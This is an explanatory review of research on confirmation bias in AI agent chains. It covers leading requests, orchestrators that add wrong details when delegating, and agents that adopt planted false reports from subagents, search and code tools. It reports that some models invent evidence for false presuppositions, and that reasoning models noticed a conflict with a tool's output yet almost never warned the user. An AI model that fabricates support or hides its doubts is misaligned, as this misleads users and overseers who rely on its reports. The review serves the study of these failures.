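An agent can also mistake its own guess for a finding when it puts the guess into a request. An agent that suspects the fertiliser works and asks only for evidence that it does may count the result from the irrigated plots as independent support, even though its suspicion determined which part of the page it saw. It may then ask how much wheat farmers gain from the fertiliser, taking for granted what it had only suspected.

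### How a belief can confirm itself

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports existing views and to dismiss or undervalue information that conflicts with them. Kim and Torr (2025) take this definition from the psychologist Raymond Nickerson in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*. The bias can affect how a reasoner weighs evidence or which evidence it gathers. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), research on language models has mostly examined how they weigh evidence, for example by testing whether a model prefers arguments for a claim over arguments against it. Gathering matters more for an agent that writes requests, because the agent may never see some of the evidence it needs to weigh.

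People often gather evidence by looking for cases that should occur if their hypothesis is true, which the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha called a positive test strategy. The standard demonstration is a task that Peter Wason devised in 1960, in which people have to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. Someone who suspects "increasing even numbers" proposes 8-10-12 and learns that it fits. But Wason's rule was "increasing numbers", so tests like this always succeed and never reveal that the rule is broader. Proposing 1-2-3 would have revealed it.

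People also word search engine queries in biased ways. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites research in which people searched for "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects" and did not recognise the bias.

Batista and Griffiths also worked out what happens to a reasoner who updates by Bayes' rule but does not realise that the source is adapting to its guess. The reasoner has some initial data *d*₀ and picks a guess *h*\* with probability p(*h*\* | *d*₀). The source then supplies new data *d*₁ drawn from p(*d* | *h*\*), the data one would expect if the guess were true. The reasoner treats *d*₁ as if it came from the world. Averaged over all guesses and all data, its new belief in any hypothesis *h* is

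Σ over *d*₁ of [p(*d*₁ | *h*) p(*h* | *d*₀) / p(*d*₁ | *d*₀)] × [Σ over *h*\* of p(*d*₁ | *h*\*) p(*h*\* | *d*₀)] = p(*h* | *d*₀).

The sum in the second bracket equals p(*d*₁ | *d*₀), so it cancels the denominator in the first. The reasoner's average belief therefore equals its earlier belief.

An individual reasoner still becomes more confident. Suppose 100 agents have no evidence about the fertiliser, and half guess that it works while half guess that it does not. Each receives ten trial results, which agree with its guess 70 per cent of the time. A typical agent sees seven results that agree and three that do not. If it treats them as ordinary trials, the odds in favour of its guess rise to (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, and its confidence rises from 0.50 to 0.97. The group's average belief that the fertiliser works is still 0.50, but about half the agents are now confidently wrong.

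In this model, a faithful intermediary has less freedom than the source because it can return a positive result only if the page contains one, but a long page usually does.

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people, who used a GPT-5.1 chatbot to help them discover the rule behind sequences of three numbers. The rule was that all three were even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated their guess and rated their confidence. When the chatbot gave random even numbers regardless of the guess, 29.5 per cent found the rule. Only 8.4 per cent did when it was instructed to confirm the guess, and 5.9 per cent when it had no special instructions. The chatbot with no special instructions also inflated participants' confidence about as much as one instructed to be agreeable.

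When the instructions were to contradict the guess, the discovery rate was 14.1 per cent, not significantly above the rate for confirmation. Data chosen without regard to the guess seem to have been more useful than data chosen to oppose it, although more people in the random group dropped out before giving a final rating, which may have inflated its score.

Search agents often begin with their own guesses. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from retrieved material, and the share passed 60 per cent in later rounds. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, the agents used it less than a third of the time.

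The same researchers then removed every document that supported the right answer and left the search tool working. Without any tools, the six models had answered an average of 26.1 per cent of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. With the depleted search tool, they answered only 6.2 per cent. The agents evidently did not just fall back on what they knew when a search failed to confirm it. Some of the remaining documents closely resembled useful evidence, so misleading results probably contributed to the drop as well.

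If an agent records how likely it was to open each document, it can partly correct for its own search. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) uses such records to estimate what the whole pool of candidate documents supports. In one public research agent, this method reduced the error by 60 per cent compared with averaging the documents the agent had opened. An agent that receives a short report from an intermediary has no record of how likely each passage on a page was to be selected.

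### The same evidence under different questions

A leading request can be hard to spot because it often sounds like a normal question. Kim and Torr illustrate this with different ways of asking whether small doses of the flavour enhancer MSG are harmful. One version asks what evidence supports the view that MSG is harmful, and another asks what evidence challenges it. A third asks which health risks scientists have proven MSG causes, so answering it as worded means listing some. Their neutral version asks what current evidence shows about the health effects of small doses.

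To isolate the effect of wording, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) kept the evidence fixed in *This Treatment Works, Right?*. They gave eight models abstracts of clinical trials that experts had selected for medical reviews, and asked positive and negative versions of the same question, such as whether a treatment is safe for a condition or whether it is dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each answer implied that the outcome was higher, lower, the same or uncertain with the treatment.

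Answers to a positive and a negative question agreed 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for two answers to the same positive question. Changing the wording therefore lowered agreement by about four points, but nearly a quarter of the pairs of answers disagreed even when the question was identical. An agent that asks once and gets a firm answer is at greater risk from this random variation than from a mild slant in the question.

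The gap was wider in conversations where the user pressed the same view over four turns, with agreement of 78.4 per cent for identical framing and 70.7 per cent for opposite framing. It may be wider still for an intermediary that reads a long page, because the models tested had little to search through. Each review contained about five trials, with abstracts averaging 231 words. The prompt also asked for an answer with citations rather than evidence for one side.

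Some of the paired questions were also not exact opposites. Asking whether studies show that a treatment is good for a condition calls for different evidence than asking whether they show that it is harmful. Yun and colleagues also measured whether the answers agreed, not whether they shifted in the direction of the question's wording.

*FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) measured that direction more clearly. It used cases from law, medicine and finance, and varied which answer the question named. If a person planned to sue a shop, one version might ask whether this was a courts issue, which was correct, and another whether it was a consumer issue, which was wrong. In the multiple-choice test, nine open models answered 55 to 62 per cent of neutral questions correctly. Their accuracy rose to 70 to 90 per cent when the wording favoured the right answer, and fell to 48 to 62 per cent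 when it favoured a wrong one.

Where the slant appeared made a large difference to Mistral 7B, which was right 28 per cent of the time when the question itself named a wrong option and 85 per cent when a misleading premise accompanied an otherwise neutral question. It made less difference to Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, which was right 61 and 67 per cent of the time. An agent may therefore be able to give an intermediary some background without much harm, provided that the question does not name the answer the agent expects. But the models had to answer immediately in a few words, and Kim and colleagues did not test closed models or models that reason before answering.

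*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds that models shift towards a claim in the prompt even when it is not presented as the user's belief. When the user and an apparently reliable source disagreed, models sided with the source more often. These results suggest that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, does not fully explain the effects of a request's wording. If that is right, an instruction not to please the requester would leave much of the problem in place, because the intermediary may treat a claim in the request as information about the subject.

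### Requests that take something false for granted

The question "How much did the fertiliser raise yields on the dry plots?" presupposes that it raised them. If yields there did not change, an intermediary should say so, but this wording makes it easy to supply a number from elsewhere on the page.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether models that reason before answering are better at resisting false claims. The study turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into requests with five levels of presupposition. The mildest was a neutral question. The second expressed a tentative belief in the claim, and the third treated it as established and usually mentioned supporting evidence. The fourth requested an article supporting the claim, and the fifth demanded one with citations.

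Reasoning improved overall accuracy by 2 to 11 per cent, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of false claims. Those figures are averages across all five strengths, including the neutral questions. At the highest strength, which is closest to an agent's instruction to find evidence for a conclusion, they failed to challenge 37 to 70 per cent of false claims.

The researchers also read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B had supported false claims. In 43 per cent, the model chose supporting information selectively, omitted contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. In about 12 per cent, it invented evidence, almost always in reply to one of the two strongest kinds of request. Evidently, reasoning can help a model argue for a false claim as well as check whether a claim is true.

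These models answered from memory, whereas an intermediary can check the request against a page, which reduces the effect of wording but does not remove it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) gave models documents about health questions and varied how the questions were worded. Answers were correct most often when the question agreed with the truth, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it contradicted the truth. A false presupposition often outweighed a helpful document.

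Simply making intermediaries more suspicious introduces new errors. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that weak checking of presuppositions makes models worse at answering ordinary questions. Its test sets include questions with obviously false assumptions, such as the year in which Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe, and ordinary questions whose assumptions are true. A checker that can't distinguish true assumptions from false ones will "correct" some of the true ones.

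A request can also presuppose a method, and a fact-checker would miss that assumption. *XYBench* (2026) studies mistaken assumptions about how to break down a problem or which method will achieve a goal. An agent might ask for the average yield increase across all plots when it needs to know whether the fertiliser suits dry land. The average could be accurate and still lead the agent to recommend the wrong product.

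### The details that orchestrators add

In the studies so far, researchers supplied the slanted questions. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a model writes the requests itself. The Ruhr University Bochum group tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four kinds of facts: book publication years, the ages at which Nobel laureates won, countries' economic growth rates, and product launch years.

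Each prompt asked for several facts that a model could look up separately, such as the release years of five books. Some facts were from before the models' knowledge cutoff, the date after which their training data contain little or nothing. Others were from 2025 or 2026, after the cutoff.

The team compared four arrangements. In the first two, a model worked alone, either without tools or with web search. In the other two, it acted as an orchestrator with subagents that could search. Forced delegation required it to send each item to a subagent, while optional delegation also let it answer items from memory. The orchestrator and its subagents were copies of the same model, and each subagent started with an empty context. The orchestrator saw only a subagent's final answer, not its searches or errors.

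The table gives accuracy averaged equally over the four models and four kinds of facts.

| Arrangement | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent with search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Before the cutoff, forced delegation did not reduce accuracy on average. After the cutoff, it was nine points less accurate than a single agent, even though it could make up to twice as many searches and page visits. Across all 32 combinations of model, facts and period, forced delegation did worse than a single agent in 21, better in 10 and equally well in one.

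GPT-5 accounts for more than half of the nine-point gap. On recent growth rates, its accuracy fell from 0.89 as a single agent to 0.35 when it was forced to delegate. The small Qwen model usually did better when it delegated. Some of the recent test sets were also small, with 20 prompts about books and 12 about Nobel laureates. The results show that delegation can lower accuracy on unfamiliar facts, but they don't establish a nine-point drop for every system.

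One cause was the detail that orchestrators added to their requests. The prompt for the books, as quoted in the paper, asked for the release year of each title on a list without saying that the titles were books. An orchestrator that recognised a title could helpfully add the author or say that it was a novel. When it did not recognise the title, it often added a detail anyway, usually a wrong one.

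Under forced delegation, when GPT-5 specified a book's medium, it was right 93 per cent of the time for older books and 6 per cent of the time for books published after the cutoff. Claude fell from 64 per cent to zero, Qwen from 69 to 22, and gpt-oss from 58 to 21. Every author that an orchestrator added to a request about a recent book was wrong, although GPT-5 added authors much less often when it did not know the title.

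*The Night We Met* is a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, but GPT-5 asked its subagent for the release year of the Lord Huron song of the same name. The subagent returned 2015, which was correct for the song but the wrong answer to the user's question. Checking the subagent's report against its source would not have caught the error, because the error was in GPT-5's request.

*The Calamity Club* is a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, but GPT-5, the orchestrator, asked its subagent for the release year of the most notable film or short film with that title. The novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results with the right year, but the subagent guessed 1913, and the orchestrator gave that as its final answer.

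Single agents also put wrong details into their searches. But when a single agent searches for a film and finds a novel, its context contains both the assumption and the result that contradicts it. When an orchestrator delegates the search, only its own context shows that "film" was a guess, and only the subagent's context contains the result.

Information about pages that failed to open was lost in the same way. Under delegation, 17 to 20 per cent of attempts to open a page returned a "forbidden" error, compared with 13 per cent for single agents. On items with such an error, single agents still answered correctly about 73 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent under forced delegation and 52 per cent under optional delegation. In one case, the orchestrator told its subagent to use the World Bank's website, which blocked automated visitors. The subagent did not report the block, so the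 orchestrator kept sending requests that hit it.

The obvious remedy is to tell subagents to report pages they can't open. Stojanovska and colleagues tried this on recent growth rates. Under forced delegation, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 0.35 to 0.44, still less than half its accuracy alone, while gpt-oss's fell from 0.73 to 0.64. Unreported failures therefore explain only part of GPT-5's loss, and the study does not show how much each of the other causes contributes.

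Orchestrators seldom rejected a correct report outright, challenging about 0.3 per cent of correct reports on older facts and 0.2 per cent on recent ones. In one case, a gpt-oss subagent correctly dated the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* to 2016, and the orchestrator overruled it because its own answer was 2022.

Much more often, the orchestrator sent the same task out again. It did so after 6.4 per cent of correct reports on older facts and 8.8 per cent on recent ones, and GPT-5 repeated as many as 54 per cent of its tasks on older growth rates. Repeating a task can catch a subagent's careless reading, but it is a poor way to detect a problem with the request itself. A second subagent given the question about Lord Huron's song would also have answered 2015, and the orchestrator would have had two matching reports.

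### What a planted guess does to a search

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) of Amazon Web Services traced wrong guesses from the first query to the final answer. They built small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 very short documents, so the models could not know the answers in advance. In each world, equal sets of documents supported a right answer and a wrong one. The agent could take up to eight actions to search by keyword and open documents.

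In one condition, the agent received only the question. In another, the user also gave a wrong answer that they said they believed but weren't sure of, and asked the agent to check. The table shows how many percentage points three rates fell when the user added this guess. A minus sign means the rate rose, and counter-evidence means a document that supports the right answer.

| Model | Correct answers | Search returned counter-evidence | Agent opened counter-evidence |
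|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

The two OpenAI models mostly failed to find the counter-evidence. Luna tended to repeat the suggested name in its queries. The search tool ranked documents by the words they shared with the query, so the results favoured documents about the wrong candidate. This could happen even to an agent with no preference for the user's answer. Qwen3-Next usually found the counter-evidence but opened it less often. MiniMax usually opened it but still repeated the user's wrong answer in 45 per cent of those runs.

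A wrong guess did no harm to the three models at the bottom of the table. The other models' losses may reflect trust in the user who supplied the guess rather than attachment to a belief. When the agents stated their own guesses before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent, so the large losses are a better guide to what happens when a user gives an agent a guess than when the agent forms its own.

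Xiao and Yu also tested the order of search results. They gave agents the same first page of three results but switched the positions of the document supporting the right answer and the one supporting the wrong answer. Putting the wrong one first made agents 7.6 to 66 percentage points more likely to adopt its answer in the nine models for which the effect was clear. When agents received all the relevant documents in full at the start, the researchers detected an order effect in only one of ten models, where it was 7.5 points.

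This comparison varied more than whether agents searched. Agents that searched had only three actions and saw nine-word snippets until they opened a document, whereas the others had every relevant text without using any actions. The result therefore doesn't isolate a single cause, but it is still useful because the two conditions roughly match an agent that picks through a list of results and one that has the source in its context.

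A record of earlier work also affected how agents searched. The researchers gave agents a record of ten steps along an unsuccessful line of inquiry. Eight of nine models were less likely to change strategy after this record than after an equally long record of neutral steps, by between 3.6 and 63.5 percentage points. The largest drop was in Qwen3-Next, which changed strategy in every run without a record, in 87 per cent of runs with the neutral record, and in only 23.5 per cent with the unsuccessful one. Describing the work as the agent's own or as someone else's made no detectable difference.

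Telling an agent to look for evidence against its guess made some models more accurate. GLM-5 gained 30.1 points of accuracy while opening hardly any more counter-evidence, so it probably made better use of what it read. Qwen3-Next opened counter-evidence 22.5 points more often and gained 23.0 points of accuracy. MiniMax opened it 7.0 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. Telling Qwen3-Next to open a source for each candidate answer barely changed its accuracy. Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory, and a developer would have to test either instruction on their own model before relying on it.

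### When one-sided search is efficient

A request containing a guess is often the best one an agent can make. When orchestrators in Stojanovska and colleagues' paper added that Kristen Ashley wrote *Sebring*, the subagent found the right book. A rule against adding anything to the user's words would have prevented that success as well as the failures.

Positive tests also make sense when what an agent is looking for is rare. Suppose one of 50 additives corrodes a pipe, and an engineer's agent suspects number 7. Asking whether a report links number 7 to corrosion is useful because a yes would nearly settle the matter. Asking about an additive the agent considers harmless would almost always produce an uninformative no. Batista and Griffiths cite Klayman and Ha's result that positive testing is close to the best way to gather information under such conditions. It fails when the guess is narrower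 than the truth, as in Wason's task. If all 50 additives caused corrosion, the agent would get a yes for number 7 and stop without discovering the other 49.

In *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) review earlier suggestions that the bias suits creatures with limited memory or scarce resources, because concentrating on one hypothesis can be less demanding. They find that these accounts offer limited insight into whether the bias is rational, and propose a model in which the best choice of evidence is biased.

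In their model, a reasoner has to choose between two hypotheses and can consult sources with different leanings, like a reader choosing among newspapers. Each source has a position θ on a scale of angles, and hypothesis *k* has a position θₖ. If hypothesis *k* is true, the source gives a positive answer with probability

cos²((θ − θₖ)/2),

so a source close to the true hypothesis is likely to say yes. The reasoner picks the source that minimises the chance of choosing the wrong hypothesis. With even odds, the best source is neutral. As one hypothesis becomes more probable, the best source moves towards it.

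Let *p* be the reasoner's belief in one of the hypotheses and δ the angle between the two. After consulting the best source, its new belief is

*p*′ = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*)cos²(δ/2))),

with the sign depending on the answer. It follows that *p*′(1 − *p*′) equals *p*(1 − *p*) multiplied by cos²(δ/2), so uncertainty shrinks by the same factor at every step. If the hypotheses are 45 degrees apart, a reasoner that starts at 0.50 has a 31 per cent chance of choosing wrongly after one answer and about 5 per cent after ten.

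The product *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for a belief of 0.7 as for one of 0.3, so the size of the next belief doesn't depend on which way the earlier answers went. Biased search therefore needs very little memory, because the reasoner has to remember only the latest answer and how many answers it has had.

The theorem behind this defence does not automatically carry over to AI agents. The model uses the rules of quantum probability, which allows for observations that have no joint probability distribution. The trials on a page do have one, because they are all present whatever the agent asks, so ordinary probability theory applies.

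More importantly, the reasoner in the model knows exactly how far each source leans and allows for it when updating. A friendly newspaper's report is strong evidence when it contradicts the paper's usual line and weak evidence when it repeats it. A downstream agent that asks for support and then takes the reply at face value gets the efficiency of a narrow search without making the correction that justifies it. With the three trials, it would believe 0.70 instead of the correct 0.60.

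### The missing experiment

No published study appears to keep a page fixed, vary only the slant of the request, and measure what a downstream agent believes after reading the report. Yun and colleagues come closest, but they did not pass the answer to a second model. Stojanovska and colleagues studied requests and reports together, but they let the orchestrators write their own requests and measured whether the system got a fact right.

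The experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could write pages that each describe ten trials of an invented treatment and state how reliable each trial is, so that the correct belief can be calculated. The same intermediary would read every page under a neutral request, a request for evidence that the treatment works, and a request for evidence that it does not. A fourth request would state a guess and then ask a neutral question. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) offers a realistic way to choose these guesses, at least for factual questions. It uses wrong answers that the model itself has given without evidence, and it varies how confidently the prompt states them.

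The downstream agent would state its belief before and after reading the report. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measures beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100 and also checks whether changes in a model's stated beliefs carry over into its behavior. Here, the behavior tested might be whether the agent recommends the treatment. A comparison group would read the whole page instead.

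A slanted report could shift an agent's judgement without the agent repeating any of its claims, so a check of repeated claims could miss the influence. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), an agent read ten slanted comments before making a judgement. Only 4.9 per cent of its written reasons restated a claim from the comments, but its judgements still shifted and its reasons became more negative in tone. About half of the shift remained two handoffs later, when the comments were no longer in the context.

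Researchers would need to run each request several times, because answers vary even when the wording is identical. If the effect on yes-or-no conclusions were as small as the four points Yun and colleagues found, researchers would need roughly 1,700 pairs of answers in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

The most informative variation would be to show half of the downstream agents the request along with the report. An agent that knows the intermediary was looking only for positive trials has the information it needs to discount them. If agents shown the request form beliefs closer to the correct figure than agents given only the report, much of the harm comes from not seeing the request. If seeing the request makes no difference, the agents have the same trouble as Enke's participants, who knew the selection rule and still averaged the numbers they could see.

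## How far do agents believe an intermediary, and how far should they?

Researchers can test how far an agent believes a report by planting a false claim in it. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, did this with 14 models and three tools: a subagent that summarises documents, a web search, and a program that runs code. They measured an adoption rate, which is how often an agent that receives the planted claim repeats it in its final answer. A high adoption rate may only mean that agents rely on tools for things they don't know. They also measured an override rate, which is the adoption rate on items that the agent gets right without the tool in at least two of three attempts. This measures how often a false report displaces a right answer.

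### One false claim in a five-sentence report

In the subagent test, the agent had to summarise three named documents and could send a subagent to read each one. Yang and colleagues had prepared the subagents' replies in advance. For each of 45 documents, GPT-5.6 Terra drafted an accurate five-sentence summary and a version that replaced one headline claim with a false one, and the researchers checked both. One document was *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. In the false version, the Transformer uses convolution, an older technique, instead of attention. The rest of the summary was much the same, and the subagent passed on none of the paper's own text.

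On average, agents repeated the false claim in 40.1 per cent of cases. The override rate was 26.8 per cent. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest adoption rate, at 22.5 per cent, and Gemma 4 12B had the highest, at 61.4 per cent. The table gives percentages for this test, its three groups of documents, and the other main tests.

| Test | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent summaries, all documents | 40.1 | 26.8 |
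| – papers from before the models' training cutoff | 24.0 | 18.8 |
| – nineteenth-century novels | 40.8 | 39.3 |
| – papers from after the cutoff | 55.4 | 49.4 |
| Subagent reports, questions about long documents | 94.7 | 91.9 |
| Web search | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Code execution | 35.5 | 33.5 |

Agents were most credulous about papers they could not have seen in training, which are also the papers they most need an intermediary for.

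Agents that left the subject out of their summaries also counted as not adopting the false claims, so an adoption rate of 40 per cent does not show that agents resisted most of them. Six of the models included the true headline claim in 68.1 per cent of their summaries when the subagent's report was accurate, and the false claim in 39.0 per cent when the report was false. So they passed on a false headline claim a little more than half as often as a true one.

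The override rate is also less certain than the adoption rate. The models' unaided summaries contained the true claim only 28.8 per cent of the time, so there was often nothing to override, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 14.9 to 40.7 per cent.

Questions with fixed options leave less room for omission. Yang and colleagues gave seven models 60 multiple-choice questions about long texts, each with a subagent's report of eight to ten sentences. The agents almost always followed the report. They answered correctly 99.2 per cent of the time when it was accurate, and when one decisive sentence falsely supported a wrong option, they chose that option 94.7 per cent of the time.

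The 91.9 per cent override rate in this test probably overstates how much knowledge the reports displaced, because some of the overridden answers were probably lucky guesses. Without a report, the models answered 40.3 per cent of questions correctly, and guessing among four options would score 25 per cent. A model that only guessed would be right in at least two of three attempts on about 16 per cent of questions.

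The search test gives better evidence that search results can displace a model's existing knowledge. All 14 models could identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but after reading altered search results, several switched to Albert II, a monkey that had reached space earlier without orbiting. Models adopted the planted answer 68.0 per cent of the time when it had once been true or was easy to confuse with the right one, such as Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor, but only 12.6 per cent of the time when it came from an unrelated question, such as "11" as the chancellor's name. Agents evidently reject some implausible answers, but an intermediary's ordinary mistakes are likely to be plausible.

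More capable models had the same problem. The team ran the search test on four of them, with 90 questions each.

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2 | 40.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9 | 34.9 |

These figures are rough because they come from one run per question. For example, the interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 14 to 55 per cent. The team did not give these four models the subagent test.

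It is unclear whether greater capability makes agents more sceptical. Among the 14 models, larger ones generally adopted less of the tools' output, though not with every tool. Wang and Vemuri's *When the Tool Decides* (2026) found the reverse with a graph neural network, a model that makes predictions from the links between items. Agents adopted its output wholesale, and those built on stronger models did so more completely, even when they could have done better without it.

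Agents don't seem to trust subagents merely because they are tools. When Yang and colleagues put the same false summaries in the prompt as the user's own findings, six models adopted them 36.7 per cent of the time, compared with 39.0 per cent when they came from a subagent. With code, the source made a much larger difference. The models adopted a wrong number 40.2 per cent of the time when it came from the code tool and 1.8 per cent when the user supplied it. The prompt for the code tool also told agents to use the tool to solve the problem, which may explain part of that gap.

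### Doubts that never reach the user

An agent can repeat a claim that it has reason to doubt. Yang and colleagues took runs from the search and code tests in which the model adopted a false result, and looked for such doubts in its reasoning just before the final answer. The two Qwen models that reason before answering are the most informative because their full reasoning is available.

In the code test, these models mentioned a conflict or problem with the tool's output in 88 and 96 per cent of such runs, and their reasoning contained the correct value in 73 and 64 per cent. In the search test, they mentioned a conflict in 50 and 59 per cent and the correct answer in 18 and 29 per cent. The two models adopted the false result in 1,401 search answers and warned the user in only one of them.

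Most other models rarely gave warnings either. Across the search and code tests, 4.2 per cent of answers that adopted a false result included a warning. Excluding Muse Glimmer 30B, which warned users in about half of its search answers, the figure was 1.5 per cent.

The category for mentions of a conflict also included remarks about rounding and formatting, so not every mention was a suspicion that the answer was wrong. The GPT and Gemini models provide only summaries of their reasoning, so the low rates for the GPT models, between 4 and 15 per cent, may reflect what those summaries left out. The team did not analyse reasoning from the subagent test. If agents treat subagents' reports in the same way, a model in the middle of a chain could pass a claim to the orchestrator above it with no sign of the doubts in its reasoning.

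### What reduces adoption

Yang and colleagues tried adding three instructions to the prompts of six models. "Compare" was an instruction to check the central claim against what the agent already knew. "Verify" was to make one different follow-up check if a report conflicted with the agent's knowledge or the task. "Disclose" was to state any competing claims in the answer and explain which one the agent used. In the table, "right" is the percentage of correct answers when the tool was accurate, and "adopted" is the adoption rate when it was not.

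| Instruction | Subagent: right | Subagent: adopted | Search: right | Search: adopted | Code: right | Code: adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 | 39.0 | 94.2 | 75.4 | 99.8 | 40.2 |
| Compare | 63.7 | 29.3 | 90.9 | 67.6 | 100.0 | 31.2 |
| Verify | 69.9 | 35.2 | 94.2 | 70.0 | 99.9 | 30.4 |
| Disclose | 66.4 | 38.0 | 93.3 | 72.0 | 99.9 | 38.6 |

Comparing reduced adoption most for subagents and search, but it also made agents reject or omit more true information. With accurate search results, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 90.7 to 71.5 per cent. Verifying helped less but had almost no downside, so the researchers recommend it as a starting point. The averages combine very different results from individual models. In the subagent test, the instruction to verify cut GPT-OSS-20B's adoption by 18.5 points but raised Qwen3-30B's by 6.8.

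The benefit of the instruction to verify depended on what agents already knew. For novels, it reduced adoption from 33.0 to 23.5 per cent. For papers published after the training cutoff, adoption was 58.2 per cent without the instruction and 58.3 with it. This is what one would expect if the instruction works only when a report conflicts with what the agent knows, because an agent that knows nothing about a paper cannot notice a conflict.

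The experiment also made verification harder than usual. A second request about the same document returned the same false summary word for word, and new searches returned results altered to support the same wrong answer. A follow-up check could make an agent more cautious, but it could not reveal the correct answer. An agent that can open the source itself should gain more from the same instruction.

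Labelling search results with a source or a reliability rating had little effect, even when the team told agents to consider the labels. Adoption was 75.4 per cent without labels, 70.3 per cent with reliability marked "low" and 74.9 per cent with it marked "high". It was 71.5 per cent with a reliability score of 0.10 and 73.7 per cent with a score of 0.95, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Adoption was between 71.1 and 72.4 per cent when the label named Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X as the source. Without the instruction to consider the labels, none had a clear effect on average.

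Training helped little and sometimes did harm. Yang and colleagues trained three open models on search tasks in several ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate successful examples, lowered accuracy with correct results in all three. It raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption by 12.1 points, and by 9.7 when the examples included some that resisted false results.
- Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one response to another, lowered adoption in all three, but by only 1 to 5 points.
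- Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers lowered adoption by 2.5 points in one model and raised it slightly in the other two.

A fourth method, in which a smaller Gemma model learned from a teacher model, lowered accuracy with correct results from 93.1 per cent to 73.0 per cent or less and slightly raised adoption. The experiments were small, and the three methods in the list each used a few hundred examples or questions, so larger training runs might do better.

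The team recorded three models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text, just after the code tool returned a result. From these activations, a simple classifier could tell correct results from false ones almost perfectly, even though the models had accepted both. The researchers then tried steering, adding a fixed pattern to the activations to push the model towards the state it is in when a result is false. A gentle push reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption from 58 to 45 per cent and raised its accuracy with false results from 23 to 29 per cent. A push four times as strong cut adoption to 3 per cent, but accuracy with correct results fell from 100 to 10 per cent. In the other two models, steering in this direction produced no real gain in accuracy.

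Arithmetic suits such methods because a model can often work out the answer itself. When a subagent misreports a paper the model has never seen, there may be no trace of the error for a classifier to find.

All these experiments used planted falsehoods, but many failures of real intermediaries are omissions. If a report leaves out the dry plots, it gives the agent no false sentence to repeat, so the adoption rate is undefined. Nothing in the report conflicts with the agent's knowledge, so an instruction triggered by conflict would not help. Every altered report was also false, and nobody told the agents how often to expect false reports. The rates measure how agents behave when a trusted tool fails, but not how often they end up with false beliefs in ordinary use.

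### When is it reasonable to believe a report?

Agents sometimes ought to believe a report, even when it turns out to be false. Philosophers ask a similar question about testimony, which is what we learn from what other people tell us. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) note in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* that much of what we believe we know comes from testimony.

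Reductionists, who usually trace their view to David Hume, hold that we need independent reasons to believe a speaker, such as a good track record. On this view, an agent needs some evidence that a subagent reads papers accurately before it accepts the subagent's report on an unfamiliar paper. Anti-reductionists, who look back to Thomas Reid, hold that we may believe a speaker unless we have a reason for doubt, so the agent does nothing wrong by accepting the report without that evidence. On either view, an agent that knows the Transformer uses attention has a reason to doubt a report that it doesn't, and is harder to excuse if it repeats that claim without a warning.

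Neither view determines how far a belief should move. For that we need a model of the reporter. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, place reporters between a truth-teller, who always reports correctly, and a randomizer, who in effect tosses a coin. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) explains a later version in which the hearer doesn't know which kind of reporter she faces and assigns a probability to each.

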